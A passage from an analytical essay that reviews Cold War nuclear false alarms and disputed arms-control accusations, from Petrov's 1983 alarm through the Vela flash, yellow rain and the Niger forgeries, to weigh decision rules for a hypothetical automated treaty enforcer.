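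*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) attributes the alarm to an unlucky alignment of the sun, the missile base and the satellite, Cosmos 1382. The satellite was almost 32,000 km up and viewed the American missile fields nearly edge-on, at the rim of the Earth. Its designers had chosen this grazing angle so that sunlight reflected from the ground would pass through a lot of air, which would absorb much of it. High clouds sit above most of that air, so sunlight reflected from them is weakened much less.

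Clouds usually scatter sunlight in every direction, so little of it reaches any one satellite. But near the autumn equinox, the satellite, Malmstrom and the sun could line up, with Malmstrom in the middle. When sunlight hits clouds at such a shallow angle, they can reflect it like mirrors and send far more light to the sensor, enough to resemble the hot gases from a missile. As sunlight reflected off different clouds, the system reported more launches.

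Forden and colleagues present this as an informed guess, but the Soviet response fits it. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently began using a backup satellite over the eastern Atlantic. The satellite viewed the missile fields from a very different angle, so a reflection could not affect both views at once.

Petrov decided that the alarm was false because he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with just five missiles. In the odds form of Bayes' theorem, the updated odds of an attack equal the prior odds times the probability that an attack would show only five launches, divided by the probability that a malfunction would.

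The strength of Petrov's argument depended on his beliefs about American war plans. Suppose he thought an attack and a malfunction were equally likely when the siren sounded. If he believed only 1 in 1,000 attacks would begin with so few missiles, but half of all malfunctions would show so few, the odds would be 500 to 1 against an attack. If he instead thought 1 in 10 attacks might open with a handful of missiles, perhaps to destroy command posts, the probability of an attack would be about 17%.

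Petrov also mentioned that Soviet ground radars showed no sign of an attack, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). This was weak evidence at the time because the radars would also have shown nothing for about the first 15 minutes of a real attack. They could give about 15 minutes' warning, compared with about 30 from the satellites. According to Russia Matters, Petrov had 10 minutes to decide, and in one interview he said he had reported a false alarm after two minutes.

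Petrov's part in preventing a war is uncertain. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020) argues that the satellites were still on trial and had no role in launch decisions. Petrov could not launch missiles. His duty was to report the alarm to a higher centre, which would have checked it against other sources. The article also finds inconsistencies in his interviews, including whether a lack of confirmation from the monitor operators influenced him. The article is hostile and relies heavily on one retired general, but Forden and colleagues also think the warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically. Soviet planners mainly expected to retaliate after nuclear weapons had exploded on their territory, which makes a launch on satellite data alone unlikely. Petrov made the right judgement under pressure, but other safeguards might well have prevented a war if he had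 been wrong.

### January 1995: a real rocket

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators saw a large rocket rising off the coast of Norway. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights, but on radar it resembled the start of an American nuclear attack, and President Boris Yeltsin activated Russia's mobile nuclear command system, according to Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019). Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crews. Within minutes, the rocket's path showed that it was not heading for Russia. Russia fired nothing, and the rocket came down near the Arctic island of Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch.

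The radar had correctly detected a rocket, and the mistake was about what kind it was. Two of the American threat assessment conferences had similar causes. In October 1979, a radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a missile launch, and in March 1980, one of four missiles in a Soviet training exercise briefly seemed to be on a path that could reach the United States. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, considered the computer failures of November 1979 and June 1980 preventable. GAO expected more false reports of launches because nobody can build a system that covers every exception.

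### Shared design faults

Both American computer failures happened because harmless data travelled through the same equipment as real warnings. NORAD tested software on its live computers and checked its communication lines with blank attack messages, so one error could turn either into a reported attack. Afterwards it built a separate test centre for $16 million and switched the line checks to ordinary test messages. An automated treaty enforcer would have a similar problem because real violations are too rare to test it on. Engineers would have to use simulated ones, and a simulated nuclear test that got into the live data could lead to a real penalty.

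NORAD also did not check that its outgoing messages matched the incoming data. It later added software to trace each message, and a screen showing what the other command posts were receiving.

A false warning can also be more persuasive when it appears on several screens, even if they all share one source. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that the apparent attack in 1979 did not look like a local glitch because it showed up at four command posts at once. But all four displays depended on NORAD's computers, so their agreement was almost no evidence that the attack was real. The direct sensor data gave officers the independent information they needed, because it had not passed through the faulty equipment.

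### Would an automatic system have retaliated?

The argument against automation is that people recognised these alarms as false but software would not have, so an automatic system would have launched a nuclear strike.

People recognised all four alarms as false, but they often relied on evidence that a machine could also have used. In the best-known American story, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, recalled an aide waking him with news of 2,200 Soviet missiles. He was convinced that the United States had to retaliate, and was a minute from calling the president when the aide reported that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates this call to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980.

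Officers also kept following procedures after they had stopped believing the warning. Podvig sees no good reason for the threat assessment conference on 3 June, since NORAD had said repeatedly that there was no attack. He also does not see why SAC sounded the alarm on 6 June, when everyone knew that the system was producing errors. He suggests that the officers were working through checklists that did not include the option of distrusting the display. A fact sheet that Carter saw, and that Brzezinski (1980) then sent to the Defense Department, praised staff for performing "in accordance with established directives".

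Hart and Goldwater defend SAC's first response as prudent, because bombers had only minutes to escape a real attack and starting their engines did not commit anyone to a strike. They conclude that people evaluated the data correctly and prevented any irrevocable step. Their defence is convincing for the first few minutes of 3 June, when dismissing a real attack as false could have led to the loss of the US bombers. It does not explain the later escalation or the 13-minute delay on 6 June. People were good at recognising the error but slow to stop the response it had triggered.

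Podvig also asks what would have happened if the screen had shown an assessment by a sophisticated AI system instead of a number. Calling NORAD might not have resolved the question if nobody there understood how the system had reached its conclusion.

Whether an automatic system would have retaliated depends on its instructions. The table compares software that acts on the first warning with software that also waits for a different type of sensor to agree:

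| Alarm | Acts on the first warning | Waits for a second type of sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Retaliates | Does nothing, because neither satellites nor radars detected a launch |
| 1980 | Retaliates | Does nothing, for the same reason |
| 1983 | Retaliates | Does nothing, but must wait about 15 minutes for the radars |
| 1995 | Retaliates | Might retaliate, because the rocket was real and both types of sensor could detect it |

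Requiring confirmation would have prevented the first three errors without anyone having to foresee a leaking simulation, a bad chip or sunlight on clouds. The software that engineers installed after 3 June was meant to detect one known fault, but failed to detect it three days later. For SAC, the military adopted a more general rule, which a programmer could also write into software. SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack, but after June 1980 he usually had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data first.

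Waiting risks letting a real attack succeed. Missiles from nearby submarines could destroy radars and command posts soon after launch, and Hart and Goldwater stress how little time the full warning system might have. A designer who fears missing an attack will therefore want to relax the rule.

The Soviet Union developed a partly automatic retaliation system, called Perimeter, during the 1980s. According to the National Security Archive, it required conditions such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership, and even then left the launch to a few officers in a bunker. None of the four alarms involved a nuclear explosion, but careless engineering could still have defeated a rule that required one. On 3 June 1980, one American screen falsely showed that 220 missiles had already hit their targets. Software that relied on the same corrupted message for evidence of explosions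 would have treated the condition as met.

Petrov's reasoning is a better argument for keeping people involved, because it shows that a person can notice that an alarm makes no sense without having foreseen that kind of error. He compared the alarm with how he expected the United States to start a war, and nobody had programmed that expectation into the satellite system. Engineers could have told the software to ignore attacks by fewer than, say, 20 missiles, but only if they had thought of it beforehand. With that rule, the United States could also have launched 19 missiles without the software reporting an attack.

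Petrov's argument that a real attack would be massive would have misled officers in 1979, because the simulated attack was as large as they expected a real one to be. Only the sensor data clearly showed that it was false. An automatic system that required independent confirmation would have handled the 1979 alarm well, but one that judged how plausible the attack looked might have done worse than a system that made no such judgement.

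The human record is also less impressive than it appears, because it contains no real attacks. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, told Carter that the American system had produced seven false alarms since 1960 and that NORAD's commander had assessed "no" confidence in every one. An officer who dismissed every alarm without checking it would also have been right every time. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one, and Hart and Goldwater asked whether officers could have recognised an attack that followed a burst of stray data, but nobody can settle either question from these cases.

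### How treaty enforcement differs

An enforcer monitoring A and B would usually have far more time than a missile-warning officer. A missile can arrive within half an hour, but a penalty for a secret nuclear test can normally wait days or weeks while air samplers look for radioactive gas, inspectors visit the site and B explains itself. The enforcer can therefore require independent confirmation without the military risk that led American commanders to have crews start their engines before a warning was confirmed. It would lose that advantage if its designers made it impose penalties as soon as its sensors reported a violation.

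Treaty violations are also harder to recognise than a mass attack. Petrov could treat a small number of missiles as evidence of a malfunction because he expected a real attack to be huge. A state that secretly tests a nuclear weapon wants the test to be small and to resemble a mine blast. If half of all secret tests and half of all false alarms look like minor tremors, detecting what looks like a minor tremor does not change the odds that a test took place.

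Finally, people soon learn that a missile warning was false, because no warheads arrive. But after a false finding that B carried out a nuclear test, B could spend years under sanctions without any event that proves its innocence, and the enforcer's engineers might never learn that they had an error to fix.

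## Real signals that did not settle whether a treaty was broken

A suspected treaty violation can stay unresolved for decades, even when everyone agrees that the instruments recorded something real. In each missile-warning scare, by contrast, officers knew within the hour that no attack was under way.

Evidence is ambiguous when it comes from a real event but leaves open what the event was, who caused it or whether the treaty forbids it. Better sensors can help show what happened, and debris or documents can help show who caused it, but whether the treaty forbids it depends on the wording and sometimes on the state's purpose.

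Whether a nuclear test broke a treaty can also depend on who carried it out. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, but by 1979 France and China had not joined. A bomb test over the ocean that year would have broken the treaty if Israel or South Africa had carried it out, but not if France had. An enforcer that correctly detected the explosion would still have needed to know whose bomb it was before it could find a violation.

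### The Vela flash, 1979

On 22 September 1979, the American satellite Vela 6911 recorded a double flash of light somewhere over the South Atlantic or Indian Ocean. It carried two light sensors, called bhangmeters, designed to detect atmospheric nuclear explosions, which flash twice.

*The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (Wright and De Geer, 2017) explains why a nuclear fireball brightens twice. It brightens as it grows, then dims as its shock front cools, because the front is opaque and hides the hotter gas inside. As the front becomes transparent, light from the interior escapes and the fireball brightens again. The second peak lasts about 100 times as long as the first and contains 99% of the energy. In 1979, the light reached its minimum after 5 milliseconds and its second peak after 53, which fits an explosion of one or two kilotons.

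Vela satellites had recorded 41 earlier double flashes, and later data confirmed that every one was a nuclear explosion, according to the National Security Archive's *The Vela Incident* (2006). But a record this short is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with about 7% of double flashes having some other cause.

The new flash also produced slightly inconsistent readings. One sensor was more sensitive than the other, so their readings differed, but for a distant source each reading on one should always correspond to a particular reading on the other. This relationship held during the first pulse but not the second. A small object near the satellite could explain the mismatch, because the sensors were about 30 cm apart and would have had slightly different views of it.

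Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, appointed a panel of eight scientists, led by Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to assess the signal. They knew of about a hundred earlier unexplained signals, which analysts called the "zoo". They suggested that the flash was another of these, and that a tiny meteoroid might have hit the satellite and knocked off debris that reflected sunlight into the sensors. In May 1980 the panel concluded that the signal was "probably not from a nuclear explosion", though it could not rule one out.

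Wright and De Geer cite one panel member's recollection that the group began by thinking the odds were 4 to 1 in favour of an explosion and ended at 4 to 1 against. By Bayes' theorem, this shift implies that the panel judged what it learned to be 16 times as likely without an explosion as with one. Richard Garwin, a physicist on the panel, recalls in *More from a Ruina-panel Member* (2019) that he also first bet 2 to 1 on a test, then changed his mind because the sensor mismatch made the signal an outlier and confirming evidence did not arrive.

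The missing evidence counts for less if searchers were unlikely to find it. Other satellites did not record the flash, but it may have been outside their view or hidden by cloud. Aircraft found no radioactive debris, but they took several days to set out. *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery*, Cohen and Burr's account of a 2019 conference of former officials and scientists, reports that John Deutch, a senior energy official at the time of the flash, called this delay "chillingly bad".

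Many government specialists rejected the panel's conclusion. Cohen and Burr report that the CIA had put the probability of a test at over 90%. A State Department memo by Martin (1980), *Naval Research Laboratory NRL Analysis of Data Relevant to 22 September 1979*, records that Jack Varona of the Defense Intelligence Agency called the panel's report a whitewash. A test would have been awkward for Carter because blaming Israel could have forced him to consider sanctions six months after he had brokered its peace treaty with Egypt, as Burr and Cohen (2016) explain in *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event*. The panel's conclusion may still have been honest. Garwin says that he and the colleagues he knew well would have resigned rather than slant their findings.

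G. H. Mauth of Sandia National Laboratories proposed a possible innocent cause for the mismatch in May 1980, and Wright and De Geer later took up the idea. The sensors also picked up sunlight reflected from the Earth. Electronics normally cancelled this background light, but stopped once a flash triggered a recording, so the light could distort the later part of the record. The distortion usually began after about 60 to 100 milliseconds. In tests after the 1979 flash, it sometimes began after as little as 2 milliseconds, early enough to affect the whole second pulse. The panel had compared the flash with 12 earlier explosions, but had first removed the parts of those records that background light had affected. It had no recent explosion to compare with the flash, because a memory fault from 1972 to 1978 had destroyed the later part of the satellite's recordings.

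The meteoroid explanation also has problems. Only six of the satellite's 24 solar panels were next to the sensors, and Wright and De Geer calculate that most debris from a hit on those six would have flown away from the sensors' view. They also argue that the flash was unlike the other unexplained signals in the zoo. Of 83 unexplained signals, 39 were faint enough to match the flash and 3 lasted long enough. They conclude that about one in 5,000 unexplained signals would have both features, but that figure looks wrong, because multiplying the two shares gives about one in 59. Their better argument is that no signal in the zoo had a first pulse that looked like a nuclear explosion on both sensors.

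Tests on the satellite after the flash show that background light could distort a recording early, but nobody can check whether it did so on 22 September. De Geer and Wright have therefore weakened the case against a nuclear test more than they have proved that there was one. Their companion paper, *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (2018), adds two independent kinds of evidence: radioactive iodine in the thyroids of some Australian sheep, and underwater sound that Navy scientists traced to the southern Indian Ocean. Both fit a small nuclear test. However, the Navy's 300-page report was still secret when De Geer and Wright were writing, so they relied on letters and documents that describe it. Garwin has said he wishes the panel had seen the report.

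At the 2019 conference, another panel member, Richard Muller, put the chance of a nuclear explosion "as close to zero as it gets" and accused the panel's critics of confirmation bias. He said that double-peaked signals were common. De Geer replied that the whole zoo contained about a hundred signals and that only one earlier non-nuclear signal had resembled an explosion. Muller's near-certainty is hard to reconcile with the panel's report, which concluded only that the signal was "probably" not from a nuclear explosion. Muller attributes the report's milder wording to scientific politeness.

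A test now seems more likely than it did in 1980, but nobody has publicly proved who carried it out. American officials first suspected South Africa. John Despres, then an intelligence officer, told the conference that the CIA's initial report had overrated this possibility. He doubted that South Africa had enough enriched uranium and thought an Israeli test with South African help was more likely. If he was right, an enforcer programmed to blame the nearest state with a suspected weapons programme might have punished South Africa for a test that Israel carried out.

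In *Possible South Atlantic Nuclear Explosion*, Press (1980) told the CIA's director that if the satellite had failed, it had "failed safe", by giving a false alarm instead of missing a test. He recommended keeping detection thresholds low enough to produce occasional false alarms. Those alarms led only to investigations, so the designers of an automated enforcer would have to worry about them more than Press did.

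### The Kara Sea tremor, 1997

In August 1997 the United States accused Russia of a nuclear test that had not happened, although computers had initially located the seismic event correctly. Russia had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty the year before. The treaty was not in force, but a test would have violated Russia's duty not to defeat its purpose.

Smith (1997) reported in the *Washington Post* article *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* that American satellites had photographed equipment going into the ground at Russia's test site on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. One analyst called the activity on 14 and 16 August "a dead ringer" for preparations for past tests. On 16 August, seismometers recorded a small tremor in the region close to 5 a.m. local time, which also fitted the punctual timing of past Russian tests.

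Within about an hour, computers at an international data centre in Virginia placed the tremor more than 60 miles out to sea. Two days later, a committee of specialists chaired by the CIA discarded the signals from Russia and Sweden because it thought the instruments there were poorly calibrated. It concluded that the tremor was probably at sea but could have been at the test site. The alert that went to policymakers left out this doubt and gave the coordinates of an old nuclear test instead of the tremor's likely position. American diplomats then protested to Moscow.

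The accusation rested largely on the tremor coinciding with activity at the test site. But the tremor was 130 km from the site, according to Arms Control Today's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997). Ringdal (1997), writing for the Norwegian seismic institute NORSAR, gave its position with an estimated error of about 10 km, though he was unsure how well that figure captured the true error. A precise location can outweigh several suspicious circumstances. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the activity and timing made analysts think the odds were 50 to 1 in favor of a test. If a test at the site had a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing so far away, and an earthquake in the region had a 1 in 10 chance of happening around there, the location should have changed the odds to 20 to 1 against a test.

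Norwegian scientists told the Pentagon on 21 August that the tremor was offshore, and British scientists later compared it to an earlier earthquake in the same sea. A Russian government spokesman, quoted by the environmental group Bellona (1997), also correctly placed it under the Kara Sea and called it natural activity. Yet American officials still described the event as unresolved in late September, according to *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty* (Richards and Kim, 1997). In October a White House official said it was more likely than not an explosion.

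The CIA gave its final view on 4 November, 80 days after the tremor. Its *Review of Activity and Events Related to Russian Nuclear Test Site* (1997) said that the event was not nuclear and was almost certainly unconnected with the test site, but that experts could not be certain whether it was an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion. One technical reason for caution was that Ringdal had been unable to determine the tremor's depth. A later study, *Comparison of Location Procedures*, concluded that it was most likely an earthquake 10 to 30 km down, far below any nuclear test.

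The people who had made the charge also found it difficult to admit the mistake. According to a publication from FAS, an American scientists' organisation, high officials found it hard to say that an allegation was false once it had passed up the chain of command.

It was also unclear whether the activity at the site had broken the treaty. Russia said it had carried out weapons experiments that involved no nuclear fission, and the United States had conducted similar experiments in Nevada that summer. These were lawful if no nuclear explosion took place. Neither country had outside observers at its experiments, so an enforcer would have had to accept both denials, reject both or find a way to treat the two countries differently.

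### The Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983 to 1989

In 1983, American satellites discovered the Krasnoyarsk radar, a huge installation under construction in central Siberia, about 750 km from the nearest border. Everyone knew it was a radar and that the Soviet Union was building it, but the American and Soviet governments disagreed about what it was for.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted each side's defences against nuclear missiles. It allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because one deep inside the country could also help guide interceptors. The negotiators limited the power and antenna size of other large radars, but exempted those that tracked objects in space or helped verify arms control. Whether a radar above that limit in Siberia broke the treaty therefore depended on whether it was for tracking satellites or warning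 of missiles.

The Soviet government said that the radar was for tracking satellites. American officials replied that it looked like known Soviet early-warning radars and pointed north-east across thousands of kilometres of Soviet territory, where it would fill a gap in missile-warning coverage. In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the radar was "almost certainly" a violation, and a year later it dropped the words "almost certainly". Moscow made its own accusations about American radars in Greenland and Britain. Members of the US Congress visited the unfinished site in 1987, but what they saw did not end the dispute.

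In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to his country's parliament that the radar violated the treaty, as the United States had claimed for almost six years. The Soviet Union had already agreed to dismantle the radar.

More photographs could not have resolved the matter sooner, because the exemption depended on the radar's intended purpose and a radar can do several jobs. Some American officials also feared that it was part of a banned nationwide missile defence. The usual later explanation is that Soviet planners wanted to fill the gap in their warning coverage and found it cheaper to build inland than in the Arctic. The radar still broke the treaty, but a penalty designed for a secret missile defence would have been excessive for a warning radar in the wrong place.

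### The Lop Nor allegation, 2026

In the most recent case, the American arms control official Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026 that China had carried out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said that China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons and had used "decoupling", setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. China denied the charge.

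The test-ban organisation had already reported no event consistent with a nuclear explosion that day. In a statement of 17 February, it added that its network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at the time in question (CTBTO, 2026). The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far below that level. The organisation said it could not assess their cause with confidence from this data alone.

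The two estimated positions are about 60 km apart. One underground explosion would not normally produce two events that far apart, but positions calculated from such weak signals can be badly wrong. Independent seismologists have the same shortage of data.

DiNanno's claim about decoupling makes the weak signal even less informative. An American experiment in 1966 suggested that a large enough cavity could reduce the seismic signal about 70-fold, so a 500-tonne explosion might look like one of 7 tonnes. If China muffled its tests this well, the network would probably report no identifiable explosion whether or not a test took place, so its report would barely change the odds that one had. Muffling could explain why a true accusation lacks public evidence, but the same explanation could be given for a false one.

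The United States may have secret intelligence that settles the question. Outsiders cannot assess it, and the American government has an interest in the answer because Chinese testing would strengthen the case for resuming American tests. The treaty provides for inspections that could help, but only once it enters into force, which requires nine more ratifications. China and the United States have signed the treaty but not ratified it, so an enforcer would also need a rule about which obligations already bind them.

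### What a fixed rule would have decided

For each of these events, designers could have written at least two reasonable rules in advance that lead to opposite findings:

| Event | Possible rule | Finding | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vela | A double flash is a nuclear test | Test, culprit unknown | Within hours |
| Vela | The two sensors must also agree as they did in past tests | No violation | Within hours |
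| Kara Sea | The tremor must come from the test site | No violation | In about an hour |
| Kara Sea | Explosion-like signals during activity at a test site count as a test | Russia violated | Within days |
| Krasnoyarsk | Any large radar of this type away from the border is illegal | Soviet Union violated | 1983 |
| Krasnoyarsk | The radar is illegal only if someone proves it is for early warning | No violation until Moscow's admission | 1989 |
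| Lop Nor | The network must identify a nuclear explosion | No violation | 2020 |
| Lop Nor | A government's intelligence is enough | China violated | 2026 |

The better rule for the Kara Sea and Krasnoyarsk is easy to pick now because later evidence revealed what had happened, but the designers would have had to choose without that evidence. Being consistently strict or lenient would not have helped. An enforcer suspicious enough to reject the Soviet Union's explanation for its radar might also have rejected Russia's correct explanation for the tremor.

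Requiring a second kind of sensor is not enough either, although that rule would have stopped most of the false missile alarms. In 1997, satellite photographs and seismic signals both seemed to point to a Russian test, and the instruments shared no faults. But the photographs showed work on the island, and the seismic signals came from an earthquake at sea. An enforcer would need evidence that both instruments had recorded the same event, such as radioactive gas that winds could have carried from the tremor's location.

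Negotiators can make some violations easier to recognise by banning what sensors can detect instead of what a state intends. If the 1972 treaty had banned every large radar away from the border, software could have found the Krasnoyarsk violation from a photograph. But neither country could then have built space-tracking radars inland, and they would have had to agree when a building site becomes a radar, since the Krasnoyarsk station never operated. Clearer bans are of limited use for nuclear tests, because the network would still be unable to identify very small explosions.

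The enforcer could also leave a case open. Several former officials at the Vela conference still favoured a verdict of "not proven", which describes the evidence better than "guilty" or "innocent". Leaving the case open avoids punishing a state on weak evidence, but if the flash was a nuclear test, the culprit has gone unpunished for 47 years. A deadline would force a decision without improving the evidence. In 1980 the public did not know about the satellite's memory fault or the early background light, and most of the documents Wright and De Geer relied on came out around 2006. An enforcer that had closed the case after a year would have needed a rule for reopening it about 25 years later.

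## Accusations that rested on mistaken or forged evidence

The instruments that recorded the Vela flash and the Kara Sea tremor detected something real, but governments have also made accusations without any genuine evidence of a violation. Investigators may misread real material, for example by mistaking a natural stain for poison. Witnesses may invent stories, and documents may be forged. An automated enforcer that reads reports and papers as well as sensor data could receive all three kinds of false evidence.

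### Yellow rain

On 13 September 1981, the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, announced in West Berlin that the United States had physical evidence of toxin warfare in Southeast Asia. The US accused the Soviet Union of supplying its allies in Laos and Vietnam with trichothecenes, which are poisons made by moulds. The supposed victims were Khmer Rouge soldiers in Cambodia and the Hmong, a highland people in Laos, many of whom had fought for the CIA. If the charge was true, the Soviet Union had broken the Biological Weapons Convention and the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons.

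Hmong refugees described a yellow liquid that fell from aircraft like rain, and handed over leaves with yellow spots. But when US Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxin weapons, his physical evidence was a single test on a different sample, as *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) found from declassified memos. A Thai officer had supplied vegetation from a part of Cambodia where soldiers had fallen ill, and a University of Minnesota laboratory reported trichothecenes, a group of fungal toxins, in it. An American embassy doctor had already examined patients from the area and blamed malaria, other natural diseases or battle fatigue. When the State Department asked to publish the result, army analysts thought this "ill-advised" without further tests. Officials told them the news would get out anyway, and Haig gave his speech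 13 days later.

In January 1982, a scientist at Porton Down, Britain's chemical defence laboratory, examined some yellow rain under a microscope and found that it was mostly pollen. American investigators had had samples since 1979. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) reports that laboratories in several countries eventually examined at least 100 samples, and that every one was mainly pollen.

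American officials responded by arguing that the pollen was part of the weapon. Sharon Watson, the army analyst who had first suspected trichothecenes, told reporters that pollen helped carry the toxins into the lungs and called the agent a "very clever, clever mixture". But a factory-made agent should have contained much the same pollen throughout. Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found that no two spots had the same mix, even on one leaf, and that the pollen came from plant families common in the region. The grains were also hollow, like pollen that bees have digested.

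Thomas Seeley, a honeybee expert, recognised the spots as bee droppings from a description of them. In March 1984, he, Meselson and a Thai colleague saw wild bees in Thailand cover about an acre with hundreds of thousands of yellow spots. The bees were flying almost too high to notice.

Other laboratories could not confirm the toxin findings either. The US Army's chemical laboratory found no trichothecenes in 251 samples from alleged attacks, and British, French and Swedish defence laboratories found none in theirs. The Minnesota laboratory had worked with large amounts of the same toxins for years, so traces could have contaminated its tests. It had reported toxins in nearly 40% of blood and urine samples from alleged victims, but Meselson and Robinson cite an internal American report from 1987 that lists positive results for 24 of 146 control subjects (16%). If both figures are right, and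 every alleged victim had been exposed, a positive test would multiply the odds of exposure by only about 2.4.

The refugees' testimony was weaker than it had seemed. Interpreters had selected people who said they had seen attacks, and the army's questionnaire assumed that an attack had happened. From 1983, a team from the State and Defense departments interviewed some witnesses again. One man who had described watching six people die now said that he had only heard about it. Three neighbouring families could not agree on the date of an attack to within four months. Haig's report to Congress had stated that intelligence placed military activity at the time and place of every reported lethal attack, but this was poor corroboration because the dates were so uncertain and military activity is common in a war zone.

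Tucker (2001) sets out the remaining arguments for the charge in *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy*. People in widely separated places had reported similar attacks, and the toxins might have decayed before government laboratories tested for them. One experiment found that trichothecenes on leaves disappear within a week. But the yellow powder that gave Minnesota's highest reading reached the laboratory seven months after the alleged attack, so quick decay would make that result harder to explain. Portions of the powder later tested negative at the American and British defence laboratories.

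The bee explanation accounts for the yellow spots, but it does not rule out the use of chemical weapons in Laos. Meselson helped develop the explanation and is a party to the dispute, though much of the evidence against the accusation came from the American government's own investigators.

By the time of the bee study, the United States had protested to Moscow, taken the charge to the United Nations and reported it to Congress. Washington repeated the charge in 1987 and had not withdrawn it when Tucker wrote in 2001. The interview team's doubts became public only after researchers obtained its telegrams under freedom-of-information law.

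### Curveball

In 1999, an Iraqi who said he was a chemical engineer sought asylum in Germany and told German intelligence that Iraq was producing biological weapons in mobile plants. American officials called him Curveball. He claimed that Iraq had built seven of these plants and that three had begun production, according to the Iraq Survey Group (2004), which looked for Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion. Largely because of him, American intelligence agencies went from judging that Iraq could have biological weapons to judging, with "high confidence", that it had them.

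The CIA knew Curveball's story only at third hand. According to *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007), he spoke in English and Arabic, German officials recorded his account in German, and American military intelligence translated that into English. Germany refused to let the CIA question him or read the original transcripts. Only one American official met him before the Iraq War, and that official was not sure Curveball was who he claimed to be.

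Curveball's claims still passed an unusually thorough review. Before Secretary of State Colin Powell spoke to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003, his team spent days at CIA headquarters checking each item. Powell's reviewers did not know that other CIA officers were arguing about Curveball's reliability. The CIA's weapons analysts had already used his claims in a major assessment, so they had a stake in defending them. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European operations, says he warned the agency's director, George Tenet, by telephone the night before the speech, but Tenet remembers only being asked for a phone number.

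Powell told the council that other sources had corroborated the account. According to Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?*, one of those sources was a defector whose information American intelligence had labelled a fabrication in May 2002. After the invasion, American officials announced that they had found mobile laboratories, but inspectors concluded that the trailers made hydrogen for weather balloons.

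According to *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (Aftergood, 2006), the arms control expert Milton Leitenberg concluded that American analysts had apparently produced only drawings of the mobile plants. An official commission had mentioned that the analysts "replicated" the plants, which might seem to show that the design worked.

Investigators found no mobile weapons programme in Iraq. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*, the CIA did not admit its mistake until May 2004, 14 months after the invasion. By then the United States and its allies had overthrown the Iraqi government. Curveball's story about the programme was only one part of the case for war.

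### The Niger papers

That case also included a claim that Iraq had tried to buy uranium in Africa. In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service told the CIA that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons, and passed on what it described as the exact text of the agreement. An Italian journalist gave the papers themselves to the American embassy in Rome in October 2002. The State Department's intelligence office soon expressed serious doubts, but the CIA did not examine the papers for months. On 28 January 2003, President George W. Bush told Congress that, according to the British government, Iraq had recently sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa.

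The United States gave copies to the IAEA the following month. Inspectors compared the documents' format, contents and signatures with those of letters from Niger's government, VOA reported. One document dated October 2000 bore the signature of a man who had not been foreign minister for 14 years, and the president's signature on another looked "childlike", according to CNN (2003). A third mentioned a meeting on Wednesday 7 July 2000, but that date fell on a Friday.

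Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director, told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that the papers about Iraq buying uranium from Niger were not authentic. *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (CIA, 2003) accepted this conclusion four days later. The invasion began on 20 March anyway, and the CIA did not recall its original reports until April. If an automated enforcement system combines several accusations into one finding, its designers need a way to recalculate the finding when one accusation is discredited.

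Software could have spotted the wrong weekday immediately, and checking a list of ministers would have shown that the signature was false. But a careful forger would run the same checks before releasing the papers, just as someone fabricating satellite images might check the shadows. Comparing the papers with genuine letters is harder to defeat because the forger may not have seen those letters, but the accused state or its supposed partner would have to provide them.

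The forged contract doesn't prove that Iraq never tried to buy uranium. A British inquiry in 2004 accepted that Britain had based its claim on other intelligence, although the CIA had decided by June 2003 that it no longer had enough evidence to believe the claim.

### The uranium particles in Iran

A correct measurement can support a false accusation even when nobody has lied. In 2003, IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces at Iranian centrifuge sites and found particles of highly enriched uranium. Iran denied enriching uranium beyond 1.2%, far below the level needed for a bomb, and said that imported second-hand centrifuge parts had arrived already contaminated. Laboratories could measure how enriched each particle was, but they could not tell from this where the enrichment had taken place.

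Inspectors needed parts from the same foreign supplier to test Iran's explanation, and Pakistan provided some in 2005. That September, the IAEA reported that the results tended, on balance, to support a foreign origin for most of the highly enriched uranium particles. An enforcer that treated such particles as proof of local production would probably have punished Iran two years earlier for something it had not done.

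But Iran had concealed other nuclear work, including uranium imports and enrichment experiments, and the IAEA's board found it in non-compliance the same month. An enforcer would have had to clear Iran of one charge while upholding others. If it had counted the particles as proof of bomb-grade production, it could have penalized Iran more heavily than its actual violations warranted.

### How one source becomes several

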